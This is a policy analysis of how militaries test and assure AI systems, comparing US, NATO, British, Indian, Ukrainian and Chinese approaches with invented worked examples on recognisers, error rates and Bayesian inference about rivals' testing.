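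*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09. Nguyen writes that the Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new policy brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. He warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, and his main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Small Wars Journal puts more weight on the several layers of pre-deployment review that the memorandum dropped.

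In-house testing lets the Pentagon use secret reports and real operators, which a civilian body mostly can't use. But the agencies doing the tests are also under orders to adopt AI faster. Nguyen lists independent evaluation among the things the government needs to build. Without it, the new arrangement would have much the same weakness as the Barrier Removal Board.

### The dispute with Anthropic

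In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, which barred using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Only the first limit concerns reliability. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can lead to a company losing defence business, and turned to other suppliers.

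Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might prove critical for national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the request to allow all lawful uses common sense and said the department would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions.

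Parnell and Amodei disagreed about who should decide when a model is good enough. Their statements don't contradict each other on reliability, since Parnell did not claim that Claude could safely choose targets and Amodei did not give a failure rate. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, but it can't see classified missions or test the model inside a weapon. The Pentagon can do both, but it has strong reasons to want the model to be judged good enough.

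Amodei's caution about language models that select targets on their own seems justified on technical grounds. The procedures in the Pentagon's own manual don't cover generative AI because methods for testing it are not yet mature, so it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that such a weapon was reliable enough. But a supplier's contract may not be the best place for the limit, because it binds only that supplier, and the Pentagon can go to another whose model may be no more reliable.

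In January, the Department of War had already ordered that its AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Under that language, a supplier allows uses that testers may not have approved. The Pentagon's AI principles state that a system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. A contract for any lawful use doesn't list them, so the programme office has to. If the office wants a language model to pick targets without an operator, it also has to take the weapon through Directive 3000.09's two reviews, with test results for that model in that weapon under the conditions where troops will use it.

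## Testing under NATO principles and in the British, Indian and Ukrainian forces

Forces that fight together often share equipment, so each needs to know how reliable the others' test results are. NATO has given its members common principles for military AI but leaves most of the testing to them. Britain has a detailed directive, India has a framework for evaluators, and Ukraine tests new equipment in combat.

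### What NATO's reliability principle requires

Defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, according to NATO (2021). Only a summary is public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out. In it, NATO and its members commit to six principles for the AI they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: they follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
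- Responsibility and accountability: people use appropriate judgement and care, and someone is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: the AI is appropriately understandable, and NATO or its members can verify, assess and validate it.
- Reliability: the AI has well-defined uses, and testers check it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off.
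- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias.

NATO's reliability principle closely resembles the Pentagon's, which is 20 months older. The main difference is that the Pentagon tests "effectiveness" along with safety and security, while NATO lists "safety, security, and robustness". A tank-recognition system that is safe and secure but finds few tanks could satisfy a literal reading of NATO's version.

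NATO's principles also treat robustness more narrowly than the White House's June 2026 memorandum, which includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. NATO members only have to test robustness "within those use cases" they have defined for a system. As with the Pentagon's principle, they can make NATO's easier to satisfy by defining the use narrowly.

The principle sets no pass mark and doesn't require the testers to be independent of the developers. The testing is to include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so a member can test and certify its own system without showing outsiders the results.

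### The review board and the testing plans

In October 2022, NATO (2022) announced the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which helps put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board produces tools and advice and does not test weapons.

One of its main tasks is to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO calls this a "process standard", which normally means an assessor checks how a team worked, not how well its product performs. An assessor might ask whether the team withheld test data from the developers and recorded the operating conditions. Two recognisers that detect 91% and 60% of vehicles could both pass if both teams followed the process.

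NATO's own organisation will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it, but member states can choose whether to use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* said in November 2024 that the board was still developing the standard, and it is unclear whether the board has issued it since. Meanwhile, the leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. A self-assessment takes little effort and may help a team notice that it has no pictures of snow, but the person filling it in usually wants the project to continue.

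On 10 July 2024, NATO released a revised AI strategy that includes a plan for an "Alliance-wide" system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (NATO, 2024). The system would use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), NATO's programme for new technology. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) calls the testing plans "much more detailed and directive" than those of 2021.

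They are more detailed, but much of the work was still to be done. In 2021, NATO expected its test centres to develop best practices for members. In 2024, it wrote that it still needed to find out which testers, safety bodies and certification services existed before it could recommend a baseline. The most useful addition is that test facilities should be able to try AI under varied operational conditions. Such tests could have revealed the invented recogniser's weakness in snow.

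There is little public evidence of how far the plan had progressed by 2026. One copy of NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) shows drones at the "Drone Summit 2026", a testing and demonstration event at the alliance's Innovation Range in Latvia. So NATO has somewhere to try out drones, but the event doesn't show that its members have agreed on a common test or accept each other's results.

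### Relying on an ally's results

Allies apply the principles mainly through national procedures. If a southern ally certifies a recogniser and offers it to a northern one, the principles do not oblige the northern ally to accept the certificate or the southern ally to hand over its test data.

According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), test evidence supports a claim about a fielded system only as far as the system tested, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures match real use. To judge such an offer, the northern ally should therefore ask which version of the software the testers ran, where and when they flew, which vehicles they included, and what they counted as a detection.

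The last of these questions is easy to overlook. Suppose the recogniser has a 40% chance of detecting a truck in any one video frame. If the northern ally scores each frame separately, it gets 40%. If the southern ally counts a detection whenever the recogniser finds the truck in at least one of five frames, it gets 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Neither figure is wrong. (The second assumes independent frames, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

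Under British rules, when British forces use AI from another country, the responsible senior officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, that officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use would meet the same policy. The check on incoming AI is stricter because the UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones.

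The British officer would need more than a certificate, because anyone reusing a model needs access to its assumptions, known errors and intended operating conditions. If an ally keeps these secret, Britain can run its own tests, accept the extra risk or turn the model down.

### Who owns the risk under JSP 936

The British directive is better known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It covers weapons, but also software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that help commanders decide, and language models used in personnel work. Part 1, from November 2024, contains the rules. Part 2 gives more detailed guidance on assessing risk and is not available to the public.

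The cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools it relies on do not exist yet. A team that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply later.

Each use of AI gets a risk rating, from minor to critical, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Minor and moderate risks stay with the service or organisation concerned, such as the army. Major risks go to a committee for the whole ministry. Critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI in weapons gets special attention whatever its rating.

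The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. That is reasonable if someone has tested the safeguards. In the earlier crew trial, the invented munition proposed 20 wrong attacks and the crew rejected 15 of them. A programme that assumed the crew would reject all 20 could rate its risk too low and never reach the officials who might have questioned that assumption.

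The risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the AI's life. The ministry also has a responsible AI senior officer in each of 17 organisations, who makes sure that rules and reporting lines exist. These officers do not test or certify systems, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), and most risks are managed locally. So officials as senior as the three in the US review might never review a British recogniser unless its rating is high enough.

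### How Britain states the conditions and judges the evidence

JSP 936 calls a system's operating conditions its "operational design domain". Teams must define these conditions clearly and tell operators and risk owners about them. They must also set limits on the system's behaviour, which can restrict where, when or for what purpose it operates.

The approved conditions are those in which the AI "has been demonstrated as achieving acceptable performance". If the army wants a recogniser for all terrain but has tested it only in desert and woodland, it can be approved only for desert and woodland. The overall score of 91% would not extend the approval to snow.

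The directive also divides data differently from the Pentagon:

| Purpose | British name | Pentagon name |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model | Training | Training |
| Helping developers decide when the model is good enough | Test | Validation and, in part, test |
| Independent checking by a separate team | Verification | Independent test |

An American officer who reads that a British model scored 93% on "test data" could therefore mistake a developer's figure for an independent one.

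Where possible, teams should collect the verification data separately from the training data. The verification data should include unusual cases within the operating conditions, at their edge and beyond them. Outside those conditions, the model doesn't have to be accurate, but the team must show that it behaves safely. For example, if snow is outside a recogniser's operating conditions, the recogniser could warn the operator that a snowy scene is unfamiliar instead of labelling trucks as tanks.

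JSP 936 requires teams to demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that fits the risk, but it doesn't set a failure rate or number of trials. When AI replaces people or older software, teams may be able to argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall than what it replaces.

An "overall" comparison can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose analysts find 85% of vehicles in desert and 80% in snow, while a recogniser finds 95% and 45%. If 80% of the vehicles are in desert, the analysts score 84% overall and the recogniser 85%, so the recogniser appears equivalent. If half are in snow, the analysts score 82.5% and the recogniser 70%. Testers should therefore use the mix of conditions in the theatre where the force will use the recogniser, and report results for each condition separately.

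### When the use changes

If a team retrains a model, it must test both the new behaviour and the old, in case retraining has impaired the old. If the force moves the model to different hardware, it must analyse the differences and deal with them. If the purpose or setting changes, the force must re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable.

Forces must also monitor how well a fielded system performs and whether its surroundings stay within its operating conditions. Even before an image recogniser built for the desert has processed any pictures, someone checking the weather forecast could notice that it will soon have to work in snow. Forces must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits until the right officials have reviewed it.

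It is harder to judge how well this works in practice. In October 2025 the ministry described its implementation as "at a formative stage". The biggest problem the senior officers had in common was a shortage of qualified people. Outside help may also be scarce. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that various factors limit both the supply of and the demand for AI assurance services.

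CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) adds that the monitoring duties are not yet written into contracts as concrete terms, so a supplier may have no obligation to help when a model's performance drops. The ministry tests models under varied and hostile conditions in the AI Model Arena, but according to CSIS, the arena has not been made permanent and has no defined way to pass its results to the people who monitor the model after purchase.

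In a June 2026 review of JSP 936, the UK defence directive on AI, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence, according to the abstract in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They analysed the directive's requirements, so their findings suggest where programmes may struggle but not how often they do.

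Britain is also trying to move faster, and since April 2026 it has sent software and AI through a three-month procurement route. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from June, senior leaders wrote that they would compare their programmes with those of allies to identify priority areas for shared trials. They also plan to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A quick test of a model on its own could be feasible, but "any task" would include finding tanks in snow, which would still require collecting images.

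### The same recogniser under British and American rules

Suppose both countries approved the invented recogniser after tests in desert and woodland, and now want to send it north.

| Question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI-specific rules apply on an unarmed drone? | Yes, JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 does not, but the manual on operational tests can |
| Does the old approval cover snow? | No, because nobody demonstrated acceptable performance there | For a weapon, it depends on the wording of the approval and whether the environment "substantially" differs |
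| What new evidence is needed? | Tests across the new conditions, including unusual cases | Tests that meet the programme's own retest criteria, with familiar and unfamiliar data |
| Who decides if the recogniser guides an autonomous weapon? | Depends on the risk rating, with special attention to weapons | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt |

Britain has a clearer rule than the United States for a change of terrain, and applies it to unarmed systems too. The United States has stricter approval rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and Congress created an operational test office outside the programmes. Britain's JSP 936 requires a separate team for verification data but does not create an equivalent office.

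American rules on testing under changed conditions are also scattered. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core documents of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway are less specific about testing under changed data or environments. Guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office supplies the missing detail. An American team that reads only the core documents could therefore miss the advice most relevant to snow.

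In both countries, the move north should prompt new tests before anyone relies on the recogniser. The American team could try to skip them by arguing that the change isn't "substantial". The British team would have a harder time arguing that snow doesn't matter, because its rule limits approval to the conditions in which the system has been shown to work.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that adds rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but India and the United States are not. The United States still reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

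The treaty has no special test for AI. A lawyer asks the same questions about an AI weapon as about any other, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target. For a weapon that recognises targets by itself, the answer to the second question depends heavily on test results.

Take the invented munition on its loose setting, which attacks 80 of every 100 tanks and 10 of every 1,000 trucks it flies over. Assume that all the trucks are civilian:

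| Place | Tanks | Trucks | Expected attacks on tanks | Expected attacks on trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert battlefield | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 |
| Northern town | 10 | 2,000 | 8 | 20 |

The munition has the same error rates in both places, but in the town about 71% of its attacks would hit civilian trucks. A lawyer could reasonably find it lawful for the desert battlefield and refuse to clear it for the town. The table is also optimistic because it applies error rates measured in the desert to the north.

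The finding should therefore state the conditions it covers, including how many civilian vehicles the force expects. The lawyer needs separate test results for each condition. If testers report only that the munition attacked the right target in 99% of cases, the lawyer can't tell whether those cases resemble the town. A new theatre or a retrained model may call for a new review, even if the warhead and airframe are the same.

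A favourable review doesn't make every attack lawful. Lawyers review the weapon's normal or expected use and can't foresee every situation, so a commander who sends the munition into the town still has to judge the danger to civilians there.

States don't have to publish their legal reviews, and most don't. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* says that Britain will always comply with its legal obligations and that nobody can delegate accountability for military effects to a machine. Outsiders can't tell from this how much test evidence a British lawyer would want for an AI weapon, but JSP 936 requires an analysis of which tasks people and AI perform, partly to provide evidence for legal reviews.

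### India's framework for evaluators

India launched its framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, known as ETAI, in October 2024. It came from the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government body that develops much of India's military technology, and is meant to give developers and evaluators in the armed forces common criteria. It has five principles:

- reliability and robustness
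- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

Unlike NATO's list, India's has no separate heading for lawfulness or human responsibility, but it does include privacy, which NATO's omits. The headings alone show little about how strict the tests are, and a force could still cover law and responsibility elsewhere.

Combining reliability and robustness in one principle makes sense for India, whose army may have to fight in the Rajasthan desert, on Himalayan snowfields or in the forests of the north-east. An evaluator who applied the principle seriously to the invented recogniser would want separate results for each terrain.

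The public material describes principles and criteria, but there appear to be no published test results. There is also no public record of evaluators rejecting a system, or of how many trials they require. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ETAI has changed which systems India's forces accept. The organisation behind the framework also develops weapons, which raises a question of independence. An evaluator there could be technically excellent and still find it awkward to fail a colleague's project.

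### Testing at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine can test equipment against the Russian army itself. In July 2025, Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform, opened a programme called "Test in Ukraine" to foreign companies. A company sends its system and trains Ukrainian soldiers to use it, often online. The soldiers test it, and the company receives a report. Ukrainian manufacturers also work directly with units and change their products based on crews' feedback.

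Testing a drone on the front where it will fight next week almost removes the gap between test and use. The jamming, mud, camouflage and tired operators are real. Testers also don't have to guess which countermeasures an enemy might adopt, as they must under Directive 3000.09.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who helped write the proposal to widen the definition of autonomous weapons, has put the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks at 10 to 20% with manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs almost seven drones for each success with manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation.

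These figures don't come from a controlled trial. Crews might save the more expensive drones for clearer targets or better weather, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. Jamming may also have differed between the flights. The gap is so large that autonomous navigation probably helps a great deal, but a buyer shouldn't expect the same improvement elsewhere.

Uncontrolled comparisons can even rank two systems the wrong way round. Suppose two brigades each fly 100 attacks with different versions of an invented drone:

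| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Open fields | 56 hits in 80 flights (70%) | 16 hits in 20 flights (80%) |
| Woodland | 6 hits in 20 flights (30%) | 32 hits in 80 flights (40%) |
| Overall | 62% | 48% |

Version B does better in both kinds of terrain, but version A has the higher overall score because the brigade using it fought mostly in open fields. A manufacturer that receives only the overall scores may drop the better version.

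Front-line results also go out of date quickly. If the enemy starts jamming a new frequency, last month's success rate may no longer apply, even on the same stretch of front. For a British buyer who wants to use the drone in northern Norway, the terrain, weather and enemy equipment may all be different too. Under JSP 936, good results from Ukraine would not be enough on their own to approve the drone for Norwegian conditions.

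Testing at the front also differs legally and morally from testing on a range. A munition that mistakes a bus for a tank on a range hits an empty bus, but at the front it could kill passengers. A frontline trial is a real attack, so it has to comply with the law of war, and the weapon's legal review under Article 36 can't wait for the results. Developers therefore need range tests first, at least to measure how often the weapon attacks vehicles it shouldn't.

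Ukrainian units could regain some experimental control without making their tests less realistic. A crew could alternate between two versions of a drone, flight by flight, and record every launch before take-off so that failures aren't left out of the results. If version A hit in 25 of 50 flights and version B in 35 of 50, B would probably be better, though its true advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 39 percentage points. But a crew under fire may refuse to fly the version it trusts less, and a commander would have good reason to allow that.

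## What a rival can learn from outside

Allies can ask each other for test records, but an analyst studying a rival state has to judge whether it tests its AI systems, how rigorously and under what conditions from public documents, satellite pictures and wreckage.

In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and governance policies that threaten US security or competitiveness. A state's rules for testing military AI are part of its governance policies, though the order doesn't mention testing. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

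### An invented Bayesian example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose that every state is either a rigorous tester or a lax one, and that the analyst starts from even odds. The rival then publishes a doctrine that promises thorough testing. If 90% of rigorous states publish such a doctrine, and 70% of lax ones do too, the probability that this state is rigorous becomes:

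(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.70) = 56%

Suppose the rival withdraws a fielded system after it fails a test. The rival loses a weapon it has paid for and admits a weakness, so few states do this without a good reason. If 30% of states that test rigorously and 3% of those that test laxly ever do it, the probability that the rival tests rigorously rises from 50% to 91%.

In this example, withdrawing a system is far better evidence of rigorous testing than having a doctrine, even though most rigorous states never withdraw a system. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common an action is among rigorous states than among lax ones. Rigorous states are 10 times as likely as lax states to withdraw a system, but only about 1.3 times as likely to have a doctrine.

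The analyst can also learn from what is missing:

| Evidence | Belief in rigour if it exists | Belief in rigour if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | 56% | 25% |
| Withdrawal after a failed test | 91% | 42% |

The last column assumes that the analyst would have heard of a withdrawal. If states hide nine out of ten withdrawals, hearing of none lowers the analyst's belief only from 50% to 49%.

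An analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. Treating five published policies as independent would raise the analyst's estimate from 50% to 78%. But if one office wrote all five on the same minister's orders, together they are little more evidence than one policy, and the estimate should stay near 56%.

The result also depends on the analyst's starting belief. In the opening section of NSPM-11, the White House states that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". An analyst who accepted this might start at 20% instead of 50%. The doctrine would then raise the belief to only 24%, while the withdrawal would still raise it to 71%.

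Nobody knows the real percentages, but the method is still useful because it makes the analyst consider how often a lax state would do the same thing.

### What each source can show

The sources below run roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Source | Does testing happen? | How rigorous is it? | Which conditions does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | They show a requirement, not a test | They show the intended standard | Few rules are specific |
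| Budgets and contracts | They show spending on ranges and test data | They show the scale of the effort | Some contracts name conditions |
| Images of test ranges | They show outdoor trials | They don't show scores | They show terrain, season and targets |
| Audit and annual test reports | They name tested systems | They are the best written evidence | Many do, unless that part is secret |
| Exercises | They show use by troops, which may double as a test | They show little if the enemy follows a script | They show terrain, weather and jamming |
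| Exports | The buyer may run its own trials | That depends on the buyer | They cover the buyer's climate and terrain |
| Accidents | They show little | The state's response is the best clue | They reveal a condition in which the system failed |
| Captured equipment | Stored records may show it | The rival can measure the result, not the process | The rival can try any condition it likes |
| Combat performance | It shows little | It is indirect evidence | It covers the conditions of that war |

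Some published rules are better evidence than others. Any ministry can promise reliable AI, but it takes more expertise to write a rule that testers must withhold certain pictures from the developers, and a contract to photograph 200 trucks in snow takes money as well.

Satellite images can reveal test conditions that no doctrine mentions. If pictures from January show 30 trucks under white nets on a northern range, with a jammer nearby, the force is probably interested in snow, netting and jamming. But the images don't show which software was on the aircraft that flew over the trucks, or how many trucks it found. An empty range is weak evidence of lax testing, because testers can run thousands of stored pictures through recognition software indoors.

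Audit and test reports are more valuable, especially if their writers don't work for the programme. They can also give a rival a timetable. For fiscal year 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, published a dated list of its reports to Congress. It included early fielding reports on the SM-6 missile in December 2021 and a version of the Mk 54 torpedo in June 2022. The list alone shows a rival which weapons the office had evaluated and when, but not how well they worked.

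Export customers have different interests from the seller and may reveal a system's flaws. For example, a customer in a cold country may find that a recogniser trained on desert data misses trucks in snow, and complain in public. But the seller may have exported an older or simpler version, so the complaint might not apply to the version its own forces use.

After a crash, an analyst can learn more from what the state does next than from the crash itself, which shows only that something went wrong. If the state grounds every aircraft of that type for three months and then fields a changed version, it has probably investigated the cause and paid for a fix.

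A rival can test equipment it captures. For example, it can use its own pictures of vehicles in snow and count how many vehicles a captured munition detects. The result applies to one version of the software, and the next update may change it.

Combat is the most realistic test, but outsiders rarely see all of it. An analyst who finds the wreckage of 30 munitions that hit nothing can't calculate the miss rate without knowing how many the enemy launched. Thirty misses would be half of 60 launches but only a tenth of 300.

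A rival that studies wreckage and combat also learns more about the weapon than about how it was tested. A weapon can work by luck despite poor testing, or fail despite good testing because a commander used it outside its approved conditions. That may not matter to a rival that only wants to defeat the weapon, but one that worries about an accidental attack by next year's weapon needs to know how the weapon's owner tests.

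### China as seen from abroad

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls the spread of AI through its operations "intelligentization", an idea that appears in China's 2019 defence white paper and its 14th five-year plan. However, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, reports that as of June 2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for this kind of warfare. In another study, CSET calls high-level plans poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and notes that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

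China also has general rules for testing military equipment, which took effect on 10 February 2022. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) says they have 56 articles in 11 chapters and cover the basic tasks, contents and management of testing. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, says the rules are meant to improve Chinese-developed technology. Xinhua's announcement is only a few sentences long and quotes none of the articles, so a rival can learn from it that China regulates testing, but not how strictly.

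Outsiders can read some of China's military standards online, including two from the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. *Configuration management* (2022) is about tracking exactly which version of a system exists, because without this nobody can tell whether an old test result still applies. *装备检验验收要求* (2023) covers how military representatives inspect and accept the equipment they have ordered. These inspections mainly verify that a factory delivered what the contract specified, not that the equipment suits its intended use.

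Two civilian standards from late 2025 are closer to AI: the CICC's *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* and *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. Testability is how easily people can tell whether a system is working and locate its faults. The CICC is a learned society for command and control, so its standards show what Chinese specialists consider good practice, not what PLA units do.

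Articles by people inside the PLA are better evidence that testing happens. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of equipment whose many trials had produced huge amounts of data that were hard to share. Nobody had clearly settled which data to exchange or with whom, and the classification codes were inconsistent. A force that did little testing would be unlikely to have this problem. Ye and colleagues wrote standards and built a platform to fix it.

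Other PLA writers discuss how realistic the trials should be. Wang (2019), in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, reviewed foreign trials of electronic-warfare equipment and argued that testers can properly judge it only in a realistic battlefield environment. Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, prefer digital models of equipment and terrain, which they found quicker and cheaper than trials with real equipment. They also propose a cycle of checks to make the models more credible. The published summary doesn't cover how often the PLA compares the models with live trials, which an outsider would need to know to judge how far to trust the savings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, still see bottlenecks in adapting to the battlefield.

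Bresnick provides the broadest picture of testing in particular. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA personnel wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Their complaints include:

- China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it lacks combat data.
- Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in war.
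- Some military data exists only on paper.
- Standards for testing AI-enabled systems are missing, and the tests are expensive.
- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario.

Some writers call for standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Others want each part of a system tested alone before engineers connect it to the rest.

Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treats recommendations as signs of shortcomings. This is reasonable, but it can make a careful tester look like a careless one. By the same reasoning, the American operational test office's requests for more jammers and better threat models would be evidence that the United States tests badly. If rigorous and lax states complain equally often, the complaints shouldn't change an analyst's estimate of how rigorous a state's testing is. They are more useful for identifying which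 conditions are hard to test.

Bresnick warns that many of the writers lack access to secret programmes, and that those with access are unlikely to write about them. Censorship may have removed other articles.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND paper, reviews more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA. Scarce real-world data was still a major concern, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. Chinese researchers propose remedies such as collecting more data, making synthetic data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples.

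The two studies disagree about Chinese attitudes to risk. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites worry that military AI could make wars more likely or harder to contain, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation. Chinese views may have changed, but the samples also differ. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which was bound to turn up many that discussed escalation. Some US experts claim that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses, according to NDU Press (2025). Bresnick's sample, though skewed, is enough to reject a sweeping version of that claim.

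A rival has to read newspapers even more cautiously than journals. The PLA's official daily publishes nothing without institutional approval, according to an article in War on the Rocks, so a rival can't use it to learn what officers privately believe.

Contracting documents are more credible evidence than public statements. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request, for software to detect deepfakes, asked for four detection models and three benchmark datasets, which means the buyer planned to measure the results. Others sought ways to find camouflaged people and to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, so the PLA evidently considers camouflage and clutter difficult.

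Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. A team with three months can't test a sensor in both summer and winter at the same site, though the PLA may test successful prototypes for longer. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. The requests also don't show what companies delivered. They are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other analysts can't easily check the details.

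Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the PLA's exercises and its fielding of uncrewed systems, because these are its best opportunities to collect real data. Parades are much less informative. The PLA paraded uncrewed systems in Beijing in September 2025, which is evidence that it has them but not that they work in fog.

An analyst can be nearly certain that the PLA tests its equipment and fairly confident that its specialists understand the problem of unfamiliar conditions, but there is little public evidence of how strictly it tests AI. There appear to be no published scores for separate conditions and no known case of the PLA withdrawing an AI weapon after a failed test. China could easily keep such a case secret, so the lack of a known one is weak evidence that its testing is lax. On the invented scale, an analyst's belief that the testing is rigorous should stay near the 56% that a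 published doctrine supports.

### The United States as seen from abroad

A Chinese analyst of American testing has far more to read, including the main directive on autonomous weapons, the test manuals and the auditors' reports. Many of these documents describe gaps. For example, the Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI from Manual 5000.101. In its annual report of early 2025, DOT&E called the manual "an initial starting point" for developing best practices. It also wrote that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone".

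Even if the rules don't require a test, a programme may have run it. For example, if an American drone uses reinforcement learning to dodge missiles, its programme may have run more trials than anyone required.

When a state publishes faults in its own weapons, that is evidence that it tests them rigorously, because publishing them helps its enemies and embarrasses its generals, and a lax state would rarely do it. However, most of the American record concerns conventional weapons, and much of it dates from before the 2025 cuts to the operational test office. An analyst can therefore be more confident about how the United States tests a fighter aircraft than about how it tests a language model in a targeting cell.

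Less of the American material is now public. The Pentagon has not released its April 2026 targeting doctrine, although it is unclassified, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Earlier editions went online, sometimes after freedom-of-information requests. The only edition now public is from 2018, although the Pentagon also updated the doctrine in September 2024.

An analyst who relied on the 2018 edition would miss the new chapter on the future of targeting, including its passage on AI that initiates actions. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new edition, so its outline is known, but readers can't check the quotations in context.

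A targeting doctrine describes how a force will use a system, which testers need to know before they can choose realistic trials. Trials in which operators approved every action, for example, would reveal little about a system that acts first and lets people intervene. Without the doctrine, outsiders, including most American researchers, can't easily judge whether American trials match the planned use.

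In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due within 90 days. A foreign analyst knows about the order but can't tell whether the annex covers testing.

### The tester's dilemma

A state may want a rival to know that it tests carefully, for example to reassure the rival that an autonomous weapon won't attack by accident. Detailed results would be the most convincing proof, but a list of tested conditions also reveals which ones were left out.

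Suppose the owner of the invented vehicle recogniser publishes its scores of 95% on 800 desert images and 75% on 200 woodland images. The rival now has good reason to believe that the testing was honest. It also notices that the test included no images of snow. If the rival waits for winter, the recogniser will find only 40% of the rival's vehicles.

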